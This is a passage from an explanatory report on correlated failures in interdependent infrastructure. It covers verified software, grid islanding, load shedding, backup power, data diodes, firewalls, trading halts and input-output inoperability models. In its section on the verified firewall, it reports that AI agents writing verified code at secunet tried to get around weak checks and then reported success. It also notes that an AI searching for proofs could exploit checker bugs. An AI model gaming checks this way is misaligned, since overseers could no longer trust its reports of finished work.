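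Regulators' powers are also limited across borders and sectors. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators have over American cloud companies, although the Dora list includes some of those companies' EU subsidiaries. EU and British regulators agreed in January 2026 to share information and coordinate inspections, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2026). The British rules cover only the systemic services that a supplier provides to finance, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). They do not cover the courts that lost their video system in the Google outage.

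The outage came only three months after Google's designation in Britain, so it is weak evidence of how well oversight will work, but regulators gained a direct way to ask Google what had happened. Under both systems, financial firms remain responsible for their own backups.

Oversight could increase shared risk if it makes companies act too much alike. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, has suggested deadlines for installing security patches, because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. Faster patching gives attackers less time, but it can also let a faulty update reach nearly everyone before anybody notices the problem, as in the CrowdStrike failure. Companies could test a patch on some machines first if they had a few days to install it, but an hour might be too short.

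### Flaws that verified systems could share

Verified systems can also fail from a common cause, because their proofs rely on shared tools and assumptions. The general proof tools that ARIA is funding could save labour, but a serious flaw in one could affect every niche that relied on it.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such weaknesses in three verified programs that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code connecting the programs to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. None was in the parts that the proofs covered. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied, and that the remaining errors are concentrated in the parts that verified systems are most likely to share.

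Even the small programs that check proofs have errors. Sozeau and colleagues (2020) note in *Coq Coq Correct!* that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof checker. Such a bug can let someone prove a false statement. People rarely do so by accident, and most past proofs still hold after the developers fix the bug. An AI system that searches millions of possible proofs may be more likely to find the bug, since a false proof counts as a success if the checker accepts it. CrowdStrike's checking program had a simpler error of the same kind, which led it to approve a file that would crash the computers.

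Verified niches can also share a mistaken assumption. Power grids, telephone networks and stock exchanges all use GPS signals to keep time. In January 2016, an error during the retirement of one satellite caused some GPS satellites to send times that were wrong by about 13 microseconds, and some telecoms companies had faults for about 12 hours. If controllers in several sectors had relied on proofs that assumed accurate GPS time, the same error could have invalidated all those guarantees at once. Verified systems can also share processor flaws, as Meltdown and Spectre showed for systems running seL4.

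In the beta-factor model, verification can make each site more reliable without making it less likely that all of them fail together. In the five-site example, each site has a 0.01 chance of failing in a year and β is 0.05. If proofs remove 90 percent of the failures particular to one site but none of those with a shared cause, each site's chance of failure drops to 0.00145, nearly seven times lower, while the chance that all five fail together is still about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Shared causes then account for 34 percent of each site's failures. Records from individual sites would show a large improvement, but they would not reveal that the risk of joint failure was unchanged.

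Proofs can remove shared causes of failure too. A proof that Falcon never reads outside its own data would have prevented the crash on all 8.5 million computers. Sharing one well-verified component can therefore be safer than having five companies write their own, as long as the flaws the proof removes are more likely than the flaws the proof tools introduce.

Proof checkers are also small enough, unlike AI models, for several teams to write their own versions. A regulator could require two different checkers to accept each proof. If someone found a flaw in one, operators could run the saved proofs through a corrected version. Many would probably pass, so operators would not have to shut down every niche while they looked for any that failed. A second checker would not detect an error in the specification, because both would check the controller against the same specification.

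## Ways to loosen the links between systems, and what they cost

Operators can stop some failures from spreading from one system to another by adding a reserve supply, a barrier or a way to disconnect. Each measure works on only some links. A battery keeps a telephone exchange running through a power cut but doesn't stop a false command, which a firewall may block. Most links are also useful in normal times, so cutting one means losing its benefits, even when the equipment is cheap.

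### Islanding and microgrids

Islanding separates part of a network so that it runs on its own resources. A microgrid is a small network with the equipment to do this, such as a campus with its own generators and a switch that disconnects it from the public grid. Once the switch opens, electrical disturbances can't cross in either direction, but false data and fuel shortages still can.

Europe's grid split into three islands by accident on 4 November 2006. A German operator had switched off a line across the river Ems to let a ship pass. Other lines overloaded, and protective equipment divided the grid. The western island had too little generation, so automatic devices there cut off about 17 GW of demand. More than 15 million households lost power, but none of the islands collapsed, and operators rejoined them after 38 minutes.

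An island has to balance its own supply and demand almost at once. Suppose a district that uses 3 GW and generates 2 GW separates from the 30 GW grid in the earlier example, with the same inertia constant of 4 seconds. The 1 GW shortfall makes the district's frequency fall by about 2.1 Hz per second, which takes it past the 0.5 Hz limit in about a quarter of a second. On the full grid, the same shortfall would make the frequency fall a tenth as fast. The operator therefore needs either an island boundary drawn around enough generation or customers whose supply it can cut instantly.

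Princeton University's microgrid powered much of the campus after Hurricane Sandy cut off the public supply in 2012. Its main generator burned gas from a pipeline, so a gas shortage like the one in Texas could have stopped it. A 2018 study by the American laboratory now called NLR put the average cost of microgrids at roughly $2 million to $4 million per megawatt, depending on the type of site. At that price, a 5-megawatt microgrid for a water works would cost $10 million to $20 million.

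Percolation models leave out islanding because they assume that a cluster fails once it loses contact with the largest one. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein, 2018) models the opposite remedy, reconnecting clusters before they fail. In a modelled pair of networks with hubs and about three links per node, losing 20 percent of the nodes in one network destroyed both. Reconnecting every cluster let the pair survive until the loss reached 80 percent.

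Reconnection happens as fast as the cascade spreads in this model, which is more realistic for rerouting telephone traffic than for rebuilding power lines. La Rocca and colleagues applied reconnection to only one of the two networks, and suggested a communications network for this reason. They describe the alternative, making existing nodes autonomous, as "difficult and expensive".

### Load shedding and restart

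Load shedding cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost almost 1.9 GW of generation from a gas-fired power station, part of an offshore wind farm and many small generators. The grid frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. That stopped the fall, and network companies reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes.

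The railways took much longer to recover. One family of trains shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and their software prevented drivers from restarting many of them. Technicians had to travel to each stranded train while others queued behind it.

Load shedding also saved the Texas grid in February 2021. The frequency, normally 60 Hz, stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, generators could have started disconnecting automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed. But the power cuts left people without heating for days in freezing weather. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

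Whether load shedding works can depend on who loses power. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) compared two methods in a simulated grid whose generators depended on a communications network that itself needed power. One method balanced supply and demand without considering what each customer did. It could not save the grid if more than 10 percent of the nodes failed at the start, because it cut power to the communications nodes that controlled the generators.

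The other method first identified the nodes that could not be saved. It then cut as little demand as possible while reserving enough power for every remaining communications node. In many scenarios, the grid served almost as much demand as it theoretically could. Protecting communications took very little power. In one set of simulations, they used only a ten-thousandth of the total load, which would be 3 MW on a 30 GW grid.

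The simulation assumes that generators keep running through the disturbance that load shedding creates. But Parandehgheibi and colleagues note that load shedding during the North American blackout of August 2003 caused fluctuations that disconnected many generators. In Iberia, similar load shedding raised a voltage that was already too high.

If a grid collapses, operators need generators that can start without outside power. These send power along a short stretch of line to start a larger power station, and operators then reconnect customers in small blocks so that the added load doesn't stop the generators. Several such generators failed in Iberia. In Texas, more than half of the 28 generators reserved for a restart had problems at some point during the freeze. Operators never needed them, but a restart would have depended on equipment that the cold had already damaged or left without fuel.

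### Backup power for telecoms and water

The Portuguese proposal for 72 hours of backup energy shows how costs rise with duration. Suppose, for illustration, that a base station draws 3 kilowatts and batteries cost €200 per kilowatt-hour. Four hours of backup would need 12 kilowatt-hours and cost €2,400, while 72 hours would need 216 kilowatt-hours and cost €43,200. For all 13,089 of Portugal's 5G base stations, the total would rise from about €31 million to €565 million.

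A telecoms company could instead give the longer backup to one site in ten, for about €57 million, and accept slower service and gaps in coverage during a long blackout. It could also use a diesel generator, which would need only about 70 litres of fuel for the 72 hours, but somebody would have to maintain it, test it and deliver more fuel if the blackout continued. Since 2020, California has required 72 hours of backup for mobile networks in areas of high fire risk.

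Water companies can store water as well as energy. The 6,000-cubic-metre tank in the earlier example lasts 12 hours, so a 72-hour supply would need six times as much storage. Water that stands for days also loses its disinfectant, so a generator at the pumps is often more practical than a very large tank.

The location of the backup also affects which failures it protects against. Batteries inside a verified control centre protect the centre from outside failures, but protecting its customers from the centre's own failures requires batteries at their sites, which the centre's operator usually has no authority to install.

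### One-way links and physical separation

A data diode is a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. A power station can use one to send measurements to head office without giving anyone on the office network a way to send commands back.

SERDP-ESTCP, which manages environmental and energy research for the US Department of Defense, tested a low-cost diode from the company Fend. The diode sent data in several common industrial formats and blocked transmissions from testers who tried to attack it from the receiving side. Fend took part in the project, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

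Staff on some energy-saving contracts had to travel to each site to collect hard drives, which could cost thousands of dollars and produce data six months out of date. Sending data continuously through the diode could cost less than one such trip. But SERDP-ESTCP found that the diode might not have enough capacity for some data-heavy projects, and that such devices may not suit systems that need two-way communication.

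Grid control needs data to flow both ways, because the controller has to receive measurements and forecasts as well as send commands. A second diode could carry the incoming data, but it would let in false data too. Diodes therefore suit monitoring better than control. Andrew Ginter, an executive at Waterfall Security Solutions, also says they remain uncommon in industry, in Industrial Cyber's *Implementation of data diodes can boost cybersecurity architecture at critical infrastructure installations*. His company sells an alternative that combines one-way hardware with additional software.

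Full physical separation removes the network link, but people still carry files between the systems. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, probably reached the isolated plant on USB drives. Separation also delays security updates.

Most operators therefore keep some connections and restrict them. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries advise operators to start connections from inside the control network, route outsiders through an intermediate gateway, and switch access on only when somebody needs it. A supplier that needs two hours a week for maintenance can be disconnected almost 99 percent of the time. The agencies also warn that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagram, so an operator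 can believe that a system is separate when it is not.

Even a good barrier between networks may not keep a service running. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and kept it shut for about five days, although investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached its control systems. NCSC advises operators to ask in advance whether the loss of a business system could stop a physical process.

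### The verified firewall

A firewall blocks traffic that its rules forbid. A verified firewall would also have a proof that its code applies those rules correctly to every possible message. When Dalrymple proposed one in November 2025, he told ARIA that it was meant to secure point-to-point connections over the open internet.

Attackers often exploit flaws in firewalls themselves. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks product whose management page accepted part of a web request as proof that the sender had logged in, although an attacker could write that part. A 2025 Cisco flaw let attackers bypass the fix for a 2018 flaw in the same component. In both cases the rules were sound, but the code did not enforce them.

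ARIA has not yet published results for a verified firewall. Its May 2026 call for proposals offered about £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for verified security software, with a separate team attacking each product every eight weeks. The call's six example targets do not include a firewall by name, and the closest is software to manage WireGuard, a popular system for encrypted connections. The software would determine which devices can reach one another and remove access when a device loses its authorisation. Projects were due to start in September 2026 and finish by November 2027, and ARIA's programme page reported no results in November 2026.

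Iammongkol and colleagues, at the University of Otago, have built something close to one part of the proposed firewall. Their verified gate decides whether a user may carry out an action through a web interface. Other software packs the request, the user's permissions and eight rules into a block of 75 bytes. The gate accepts the request if two conditions hold:

- The user has made fewer than 50 requests in the current minute, counting this one.
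- At least one rule names the requested page, allows the action and requires no more authority than the user has.

A grid company could write rules that let any operator read a substation's settings but let only an administrator change them. Unused rule slots contain a code that no request can match, so a gate with no rules refuses everything. The proof covers every combination of request, rules and user data, so staff can edit the rules for existing pages without a new proof.

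A tool generates about 4,000 lines of verified code from the 245-line specification. Iammongkol and colleagues report that their rules can express the complete access list of OPNsense, an open-source firewall with 420 web paths, and that each decision takes microseconds. The gate achieves this partly by excluding complicated rules, such as wildcards that cover a whole family of web addresses.

Secure connections also need encryption and identity checks. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes how AI agents wrote and verified software for both at the German security company secunet. A proof tool confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, and Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable verification by hand. If that ratio applied to the 27 person-years for seL4, the work would take one person about 8 to 16 months. That figure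 is optimistic, because most of secunet's proofs show only that the software runs without certain errors, whereas seL4's show that it does what its specification requires. When the checks were weak, the agents tried to get around them and reported success.

A firewall that runs on seL4 also exists. Trustworthy Systems (2025), the research group behind the kernel, released it two weeks before ARIA published Dalrymple's interview. The group described its functionality as very limited, and *Firewall based on LionsOS* presents the project mainly as a showcase for the group's operating system. The kernel keeps the firewall's parts separate, but the kernel's proofs do not cover the code that filters traffic.

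None of these designs checks whether an authorised message is true. If a substation's meter has valid credentials and reports 60 megawatts instead of 90, even a perfect firewall would pass the reading on. The Otago gate also relies on a separate login system to assign each user's role, so it would accept a command from someone with a stolen administrator password. A firewall also can't help if the substation loses power, because no message arrives for it to check.

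### Manual operation

People can sometimes run equipment by hand when software or communications fail. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies had to keep operating partly by hand for months.

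The number of trained staff limits this method. Suppose a crew needs 45 minutes to reach and switch one substation, and 60 substations need attention. Ten crews would finish in 4.5 hours, but three would take 15 hours, which is longer than most telecoms batteries last. Crews also need a way to report their work when the telephones are out.

Automation tends to reduce staff numbers and skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who only monitor a machine lose the practice they need to replace it, and that they usually have to take over when the situation is hardest. Maintaining their skills means paying for regular drills that bring no benefit on an ordinary day. NCSC asks operators whether they have a clear and tested procedure for manual work. Heathrow had a procedure for switching its electricity supply but apparently had not tested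 it.

Some systems cannot run by hand. No human can react in the quarter of a second available to the island in the earlier example, so manual operation there can help only with recovery.

### Trading halts

A trading halt stops buying and selling for a fixed time, which can interrupt a spiral of automated selling. A five-second halt worked well in the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. After the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one share-index contract, the contract's price stopped falling and began to recover.

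Longer halts have a mixed record. Under American rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. On some days the index fell further after trading resumed, and on one it closed 12 percent down, but it never reached the 13 percent fall that triggers another halt. Nobody knows how far the index would have fallen without the halts, and they couldn't remove the cause of the selling, the pandemic.

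China's version failed within a week. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent fall ended it for the day. Because the limits were so close together, investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before the second limit ended trading. Trading ended early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule.

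Halts can also disrupt other prices. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so when some of those shares stopped trading, dealers could not reliably price the fund. Many dealers withdrew, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Halts also stop people from selling to raise cash for loan payments and other obligations that are still due.

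### Diverse suppliers

Using several suppliers reduces the chance of losing everything at once, but it increases the number of flaws that could do some damage. Suppose each supplier has an independent 2 percent chance of a disabling flaw in a year. A company that buys all its controllers from one supplier has a 2 percent chance of losing them all. If it splits them equally between two, the average loss stays the same, but the chance of losing them all falls to 0.04 percent and the chance of losing exactly half rises to about 3.9 percent.

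Splitting the controllers between two suppliers is worthwhile if half of them can keep an essential service running. If the service needs all of them, the second supplier makes failure almost twice as likely. The company also has to train staff on two systems, keep two sets of spare parts and test two sets of updates.

Having several mobile networks helped people in Portugal reach the emergency number during the Iberian blackout, because they could call over whichever network still worked. But all the networks needed the same electricity, so differences in their backup power mattered more than the number of networks.

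Diverse suppliers are the main defence against hidden shared components, which the other measures mostly leave in place:

| Measure | Outside failures do not disable the niche | Failures inside stay inside | No hidden shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islanding and microgrids | Yes, while local supplies last | Yes, for electrical faults | No |
| Load shedding | Partly, if the niche keeps its supply | Partly, because it protects some customers by cutting off others | No |
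| Restart without outside power | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage | No |
| Backup power | Yes, until it runs out | Yes, if the neighbours have it | No |
| One-way data link, data going out | Yes, for network attacks | No, because false data can leave | No |
| Verified firewall | Yes, for unauthorised traffic | Partly, if it also filters outgoing traffic | No, and many sites may share it |
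| Manual operation | Partly, where people can act in time | Partly, if staff can override the controller | Partly, because it avoids shared software |
| Trading halts | Partly, for sudden selling | Partly, for sudden selling | No |
| Diverse suppliers | Partly | No | Yes, if their products differ in the parts that matter |

### Perrow's argument and the reply

Perrow's theory of accidents is a reason to doubt that adding more of these measures will always help. Each safety device is another component that can interact with the rest of the system in ways its designers did not expect. Twenty components form 190 possible pairs, and a 21st adds 20 more. Tight coupling makes an unexpected interaction more dangerous because operators have little time to understand it.

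Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A pressure relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped. Operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room showed that it had received the signal to close. They then reduced the emergency cooling because other instruments suggested there was too much water. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate, quotes Perrow's conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

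Another of Perrow's cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966. A metal plate that designers had added late in the project as a safety measure had come loose and blocked the coolant. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by an American health agency, describes his view that in such systems a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever steps people take to increase safety.

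Several decoupling measures have caused trouble. The British trains shut down to protect their own equipment and blocked the railway. The trading halts of August 2015 removed the prices that dealers needed. Even the Otago gate could do harm. In its demonstration version, an operator who makes too many requests in a minute can make no more until that minute is over. The limit slows an attacker who is guessing, but it could also lock out an operator dealing with dozens of alarms.

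Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow with evidence from aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company, which operated dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Staff there reported small errors, trained constantly and checked one another's work. On the carriers, the researchers found both strict central control and local judgement. Officers followed the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Perrow had argued that tight coupling calls for central control and complexity calls for local judgement, and that no organisation can provide both.

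This shows that good organisation can reduce accidents, but a few years without a disaster is weak evidence about events that might happen once in several decades. The examples also differ from interdependent infrastructures. A carrier's crew trains together under one command, whereas at Heathrow the airport, the network companies and the national system operator had separate managers and did not share an accurate view of the risk.

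The same essay contrasts Perrow with Leveson, who recognises the same dangers but is more confident that people can control them. Advocates of verified software also accept part of Perrow's diagnosis. In a keynote abstract from seL4 (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that the whole system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved.

Perrow's argument applies much more strongly to devices that act on the system, such as automatic relays, halts and firewalls, than to simple stocks, because those devices can act at the wrong moment. A water tank can leak, but it doesn't switch anything on or off, and it gives operators more time to understand the rest of the system. Where either a tank or an automatic device would work, the tank is usually safer.

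### What separation gives up

Connected systems can share reserves. Suppose the 30 GW grid joins a 60 GW neighbour with the same inertia constant. A sudden loss of 3.8 GW of load, as in Virginia in 2026, would raise the smaller grid's frequency by 0.79 Hz in one second if it were alone, but only 0.26 Hz if the two were connected. Sharing also saves money. Two separate grids that each prepare to lose a 1.8 GW power station need 3.6 GW of reserves in total. Together they need only 1.8 GW, as long as they do not lose both stations at once.

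Texas's separation from other grids made its power cuts worse during a storm in February 2021. Its grid has few connections to others and could import only about 1.2 GW. The same storm hit grids in the central United States, where one operator imported up to about 13 GW from further east. Power cuts in those grids lasted hours, while those in Texas lasted days. The cold did not affect every region equally, so the connections explain only part of the difference.

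Separation also removes early warning. A grid controller that accepts no outside data gets no notice that a data centre has changed its protection settings or that a storm is approaching, so it can respond only once the frequency moves. It also can't coordinate its response with its neighbours, and that coordination was the main benefit of communications in the Polish grid simulations.

Operators have been adding connections despite the risks. NCSC lists the attractions as live analysis of equipment, maintenance before parts fail, and remote monitoring and administration. It advises operators to write down why they need each new connection, who is responsible for its risks, and whether it would make the system harder to isolate in an emergency.

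Some connections let systems support each other while spreading less of the harm when one fails. France and Spain are building an undersea power link, costing about €3 billion, that will raise their exchange capacity from 2.8 to 5 GW. The link uses direct current, so equipment at each end controls how much power flows, and the two grids do not have to be synchronized. If the alternating-current lines disconnected again, as they did in April 2025, the new link could keep supplying power as long as the grids at both ends were still running.

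## How much protection comes from verifying only some systems

If verification makes a power grid fail less often, the telephone company and the water works that depend on it also lose power less often. But failures in unverified neighbouring systems still disrupt the grid. To work out how much protection partial verification gives, we need to separate losses that begin inside a system from those that spread to it from other systems.

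### The inoperability model

The economist Wassily Leontief won the 1973 Nobel Prize for input-output analysis, which traces how industries use one another's products. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to failures. Their model tracks inoperability, the share of a sector's normal output that is lost, from 0 (fully working) to 1 (stopped). The basic equation is:

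x = Ax + c

Here x lists the inoperability of each sector, and c lists the loss that originates within each sector. The matrix A describes the links between sectors. An entry of 0.4 means that a 10 percent loss in the supplying sector causes a 4 percent loss in the sector that depends on it.

The solution adds up the losses step by step:

x = c + Ac + A²c + A³c + …

The term Ac is the loss that sectors pass to their direct dependants, A²c is what those dependants pass on, and so on. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization*, a 2011 paper that uses the model, notes that the model reaches an equilibrium if A is stable, which means the losses shrink from one round to the next. Two sectors that each pass 90 percent of their losses to the other still meet this condition, but a 2 percent loss that starts in one of them grows to about 10.5 percent.

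### A grid, a telephone network and a water works

Suppose three sectors depend on one another as follows. The numbers are invented.

grid loss = 0.1 × telecom loss + 0.05 × water loss + 0.02

telecom loss = 0.4 × grid loss + 0.05

water loss = 0.6 × grid loss + 0.1 × telecom loss + 0.02

Substituting the other two equations into the first gives:

grid loss = 0.072 × grid loss + 0.02625

The grid therefore loses about 2.8 percent of its output. Of this, 2 percentage points arise inside the grid, and the rest comes through its links with the other two sectors.

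Now suppose that verification removes all the loss arising inside the chosen sector and changes nothing else. The table gives the share of output lost, with the reduction in brackets:

| Verified sectors | Grid loss | Telecom loss | Water loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Grid | 0.7% (−76%) | 5.3% (−14%) | 2.9% (−32%) |
| Telecoms | 2.3% (−20%) | 0.9% (−85%) | 3.4% (−20%) |
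| Water | 2.7% (−4%) | 6.1% (−1%) | 2.2% (−48%) |
| Grid and telecoms | 0.1% (−96%) | Under 0.1% (−99%) | 2.1% (−52%) |

Verifying the water works removes less than half of its loss, because the rest comes from the grid and the telephone network. The water company would gain slightly more if those two systems were verified instead of its own controllers. Verifying the water works gives the grid and the telephone network almost no protection, because they barely depend on it.

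The best sector to verify depends on whether one compares the effect of removing a single point of loss or of verifying a whole sector. Each percentage point of loss that arises in the grid causes about 2.2 points of loss across all three sectors, compared with 1.3 for telecoms and 1.1 for water. But more loss arises in telecoms, so verifying all of telecoms cuts the three-sector total by 50 percent, while verifying the grid cuts it by 33 percent. Both comparisons count a lost hour of telephone service as equal to a lost hour of water, which few people would accept in a long emergency.

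The same differences matter when some loss is unavoidable. Jiang and Haimes (2004) showed in *Risk Management for Leontief‐Based Interdependent Systems* that deliberately distributing the initial loss among sectors can greatly reduce the loss that follows. In the example, an emergency planner who could choose where a small loss fell would keep it out of the grid.

### How much of a sector's own loss a proof can remove

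The assumption that verification removes all of a sector's own loss is very generous, because verifying a controller does not prevent physical damage, such as a tree falling on a power line. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, cite an analysis in which extreme weather and other natural disasters caused 86.6 percent of American power outages, ageing equipment caused 12 percent, and cyberattacks and other interruptions caused only about 1.5 percent.

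In the model, the benefit is proportional to the share of the grid's own loss that verification removes. Removing all of that loss cuts total grid loss by 76 percent, removing half cuts it by 38 percent, and removing 1.5 percent cuts it by about 1 percent. The real effect could be larger, because a better controller may also limit storm damage and because these percentages reflect the number of outages, regardless of size.

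Past outages are also a poor guide to how a grid would perform under unverified AI control. If operators would otherwise install an unverified AI controller that added 2 percentage points to the grid's own loss, grid loss would rise from 2.8 to 5.0 percent. Verification would be valuable for preventing that increase, even if it did nothing to reduce losses from weather. The case for verifying grid control therefore depends heavily on what operators would use instead.

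### Stronger and weaker links

Changing A has a large effect on what verification achieves:

| Links between the sectors | Grid loss with nothing verified | Cut in grid loss from verifying the grid | Cut in water loss from verifying the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.8% | 76% | 48% |
| All half as strong | 2.3% | 87% | 68% |
| Grid's dependence on telecoms raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.0% | 43% | 33% |
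| Water's dependence on the grid lowered from 0.6 to 0.1 | 2.8% | 76% | 70% |

The third row could describe a power company that moves its control software to a distant data centre without keeping local controllers. The company's proof would be as good as before, but most of the grid's loss would now come from outside the grid.

The last row could describe a water company that installs generators at its pumps. Even with nothing verified, this lowers water loss from 4.3 to 2.9 percent, about the same improvement as verifying the entire grid. Verification reduces c, while a generator, a battery or a local fallback reduces an entry in A.

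### Limits of the model

The model assumes that an infrastructure's losses grow in proportion to the losses of those it depends on. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems*, give an example with two infrastructures. If infrastructure 1 stops, infrastructure 2 loses 30 percent of its output, and if infrastructure 2 stops, infrastructure 1 loses 60 percent. An outside event that disables 80 percent of infrastructure 2 leaves it 98 percent inoperable after the effects have passed back and forth between the two. If the event disabled 90 percent, the same equations would give an impossible 110 percent.

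A linear model also has no thresholds. In the three-sector example, each extra point of telecom loss directly adds a tenth of a point to the grid's loss, whether telecom is nearly intact or close to collapse. In percolation models, by contrast, a small additional failure can take a network from partial service to none. Haimes and Jiang presented their linear equation as a first approximation to a more general model of risk.

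Dependence also changes during an outage. Conte (2013), in *Time‐Varying Input‐Output Inoperability Model*, expects sectors to become more tightly coupled the longer an outage lasts, and uses operators' experience to estimate how backup systems affect this coupling. In the example, telecoms' dependence on the grid is fixed at 0.4, but in practice it would rise as base-station batteries ran down. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues use different coefficients for small and large disruptions, because backup power may carry a telephone network through a minor power failure but not a complete blackout.

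Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, acknowledge that the basic model averages over place and time and may overlook risks concentrated in one area. A grid loss of 2 percent, averaged over a year, could mean that one customer in fifty never has power, or that everyone loses power for about a week. A hospital with three days of generator fuel would keep running in the first case if it still had grid power, but might run out of fuel in the second.

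In a 2006 presentation, Haimes used investments to make the same point about probabilities. A one-in-ten chance involving $1,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance involving $10 million both have an expected value of $100, but no investor would consider them equivalent. Verification could be worthwhile mainly because it prevents rare disasters, even if it hardly changes the average loss, and the three-sector example can't measure that benefit.

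The coefficients are also difficult to estimate. Modellers usually take them from records of what industries buy from one another. Setola, De Porcellinis and Sforna (2009), in *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using the input–output inoperability model*, warn that financial data capture only one aspect of dependency. A water company may spend little on telephone lines and still be unable to run remote pumps without them.

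Sprintson and Oughton tested several versions of input-output modelling on three American blackouts. Switching data sources, for example from household interruptions to satellite images of lights at night, changed some loss estimates by about half. These choices affected the estimated size of the loss more than the estimated pattern of links between sectors. Sprintson and Oughton also cite research in which static models overestimated losses by up to 41 percent, and by nearly 70 percent in some comparisons with models that followed events over time.

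In *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, Oosterhaven (2017) argues that the inoperability input-output model leaves out most of a disaster's positive indirect effects and is therefore unsuitable for deciding which industries need help first. For example, after a pipeline in Washington State ruptured in 1999 and closed for more than a year, tanker trucks and barges carried petrol instead. Prices rose, but the fuel still arrived, and the hauliers gained business. The objection applies directly to choosing which sectors to verify.

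This is a strong objection to using the model to rank every industry in a country, but a weaker one for a few services that customers can't quickly replace, such as grid power and piped water. For those services, the invented or uncertain coefficients are a bigger problem. The example is still useful for comparing how verification and backup supplies work, but its percentages are unsuitable as forecasts.

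### Choosing which nodes to protect

The input-output model treats a whole grid as one unit, so an operator can't use it to choose which substations or telephone exchanges to protect. Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues studied this question in *Towards designing robust coupled networks* (2011), using a percolation model of two networks. They looked for the smallest number of nodes that would have to be autonomous, meaning able to keep working when the other network fails, to prevent a sudden collapse.

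They measured robustness by removing nodes one at a time and averaging the share that remained in the largest connected cluster. They then compared several ways of choosing the autonomous nodes, including these:

- Choose them at random.
- Choose the nodes with the most links.
- Choose the nodes with the highest betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest routes between other nodes pass through a node.

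For random networks with an average of four links per node, about 40 percent of nodes had to be autonomous to prevent a sudden collapse if the researchers chose them at random. Choosing the nodes with the most links reduced this to about 10 percent. (The 40 percent figure is lower than the 50 percent that Bashan and colleagues calculated because here the initial failures hit only one network.)

Choosing the autonomous nodes carefully also let the networks survive more damage. When a random 10 percent of nodes were autonomous, the networks collapsed after about 45 percent of the nodes in one network had failed. When the autonomous nodes were those with the most links in each network, the limit rose to about 65 percent and the decline became gradual. The paper at one point gives the coupling fraction for this test as 0.1, but it should be 0.9, since 90 percent of the nodes still depended on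 the other network.

In networks made of several dense clusters, choosing systems by betweenness worked better than choosing them by number of links. Suppose two cities each have a dense telephone network, and a single exchange connects them. The exchange has only two links, but its betweenness is very high because every call between the cities passes through it.

In an existing system, the protection also depends on which network the operator uses to choose the autonomous nodes. When failures began in network A, making its best-connected nodes autonomous was hardly better than choosing at random, because the initial failures could still hit them. Breaking the dependence of network B's best-connected nodes on A worked much better. For example, a small power station might supply the country's busiest telephone exchange. If the station fails and the exchange goes down, the loss of communications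 can disable many other power stations. A regulator who protected only the largest power stations would leave the exchange dependent on the small one.

Schneider and colleagues also applied the method to a map of Italy with 310 power-grid nodes and 39 communication servers, each linked to the nearest power station. They simulated the random failure of 14 servers. Making only the four servers with the highest betweenness autonomous markedly reduced the chance that other nodes would stop working. If all 39 servers were equally likely to fail at the start, there was about an 85 percent chance that at least one of those four was among the 14, so the benefit did not require all four to survive.

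The Italian result is good evidence that a few nodes can matter much more than the rest in a network of this shape. It is weaker evidence about real blackouts, because the model still assumes that a node fails as soon as its partner does. Calculating betweenness also requires a map of the network, and there may be no map of the links between companies.

### Verified nodes still need a fallback

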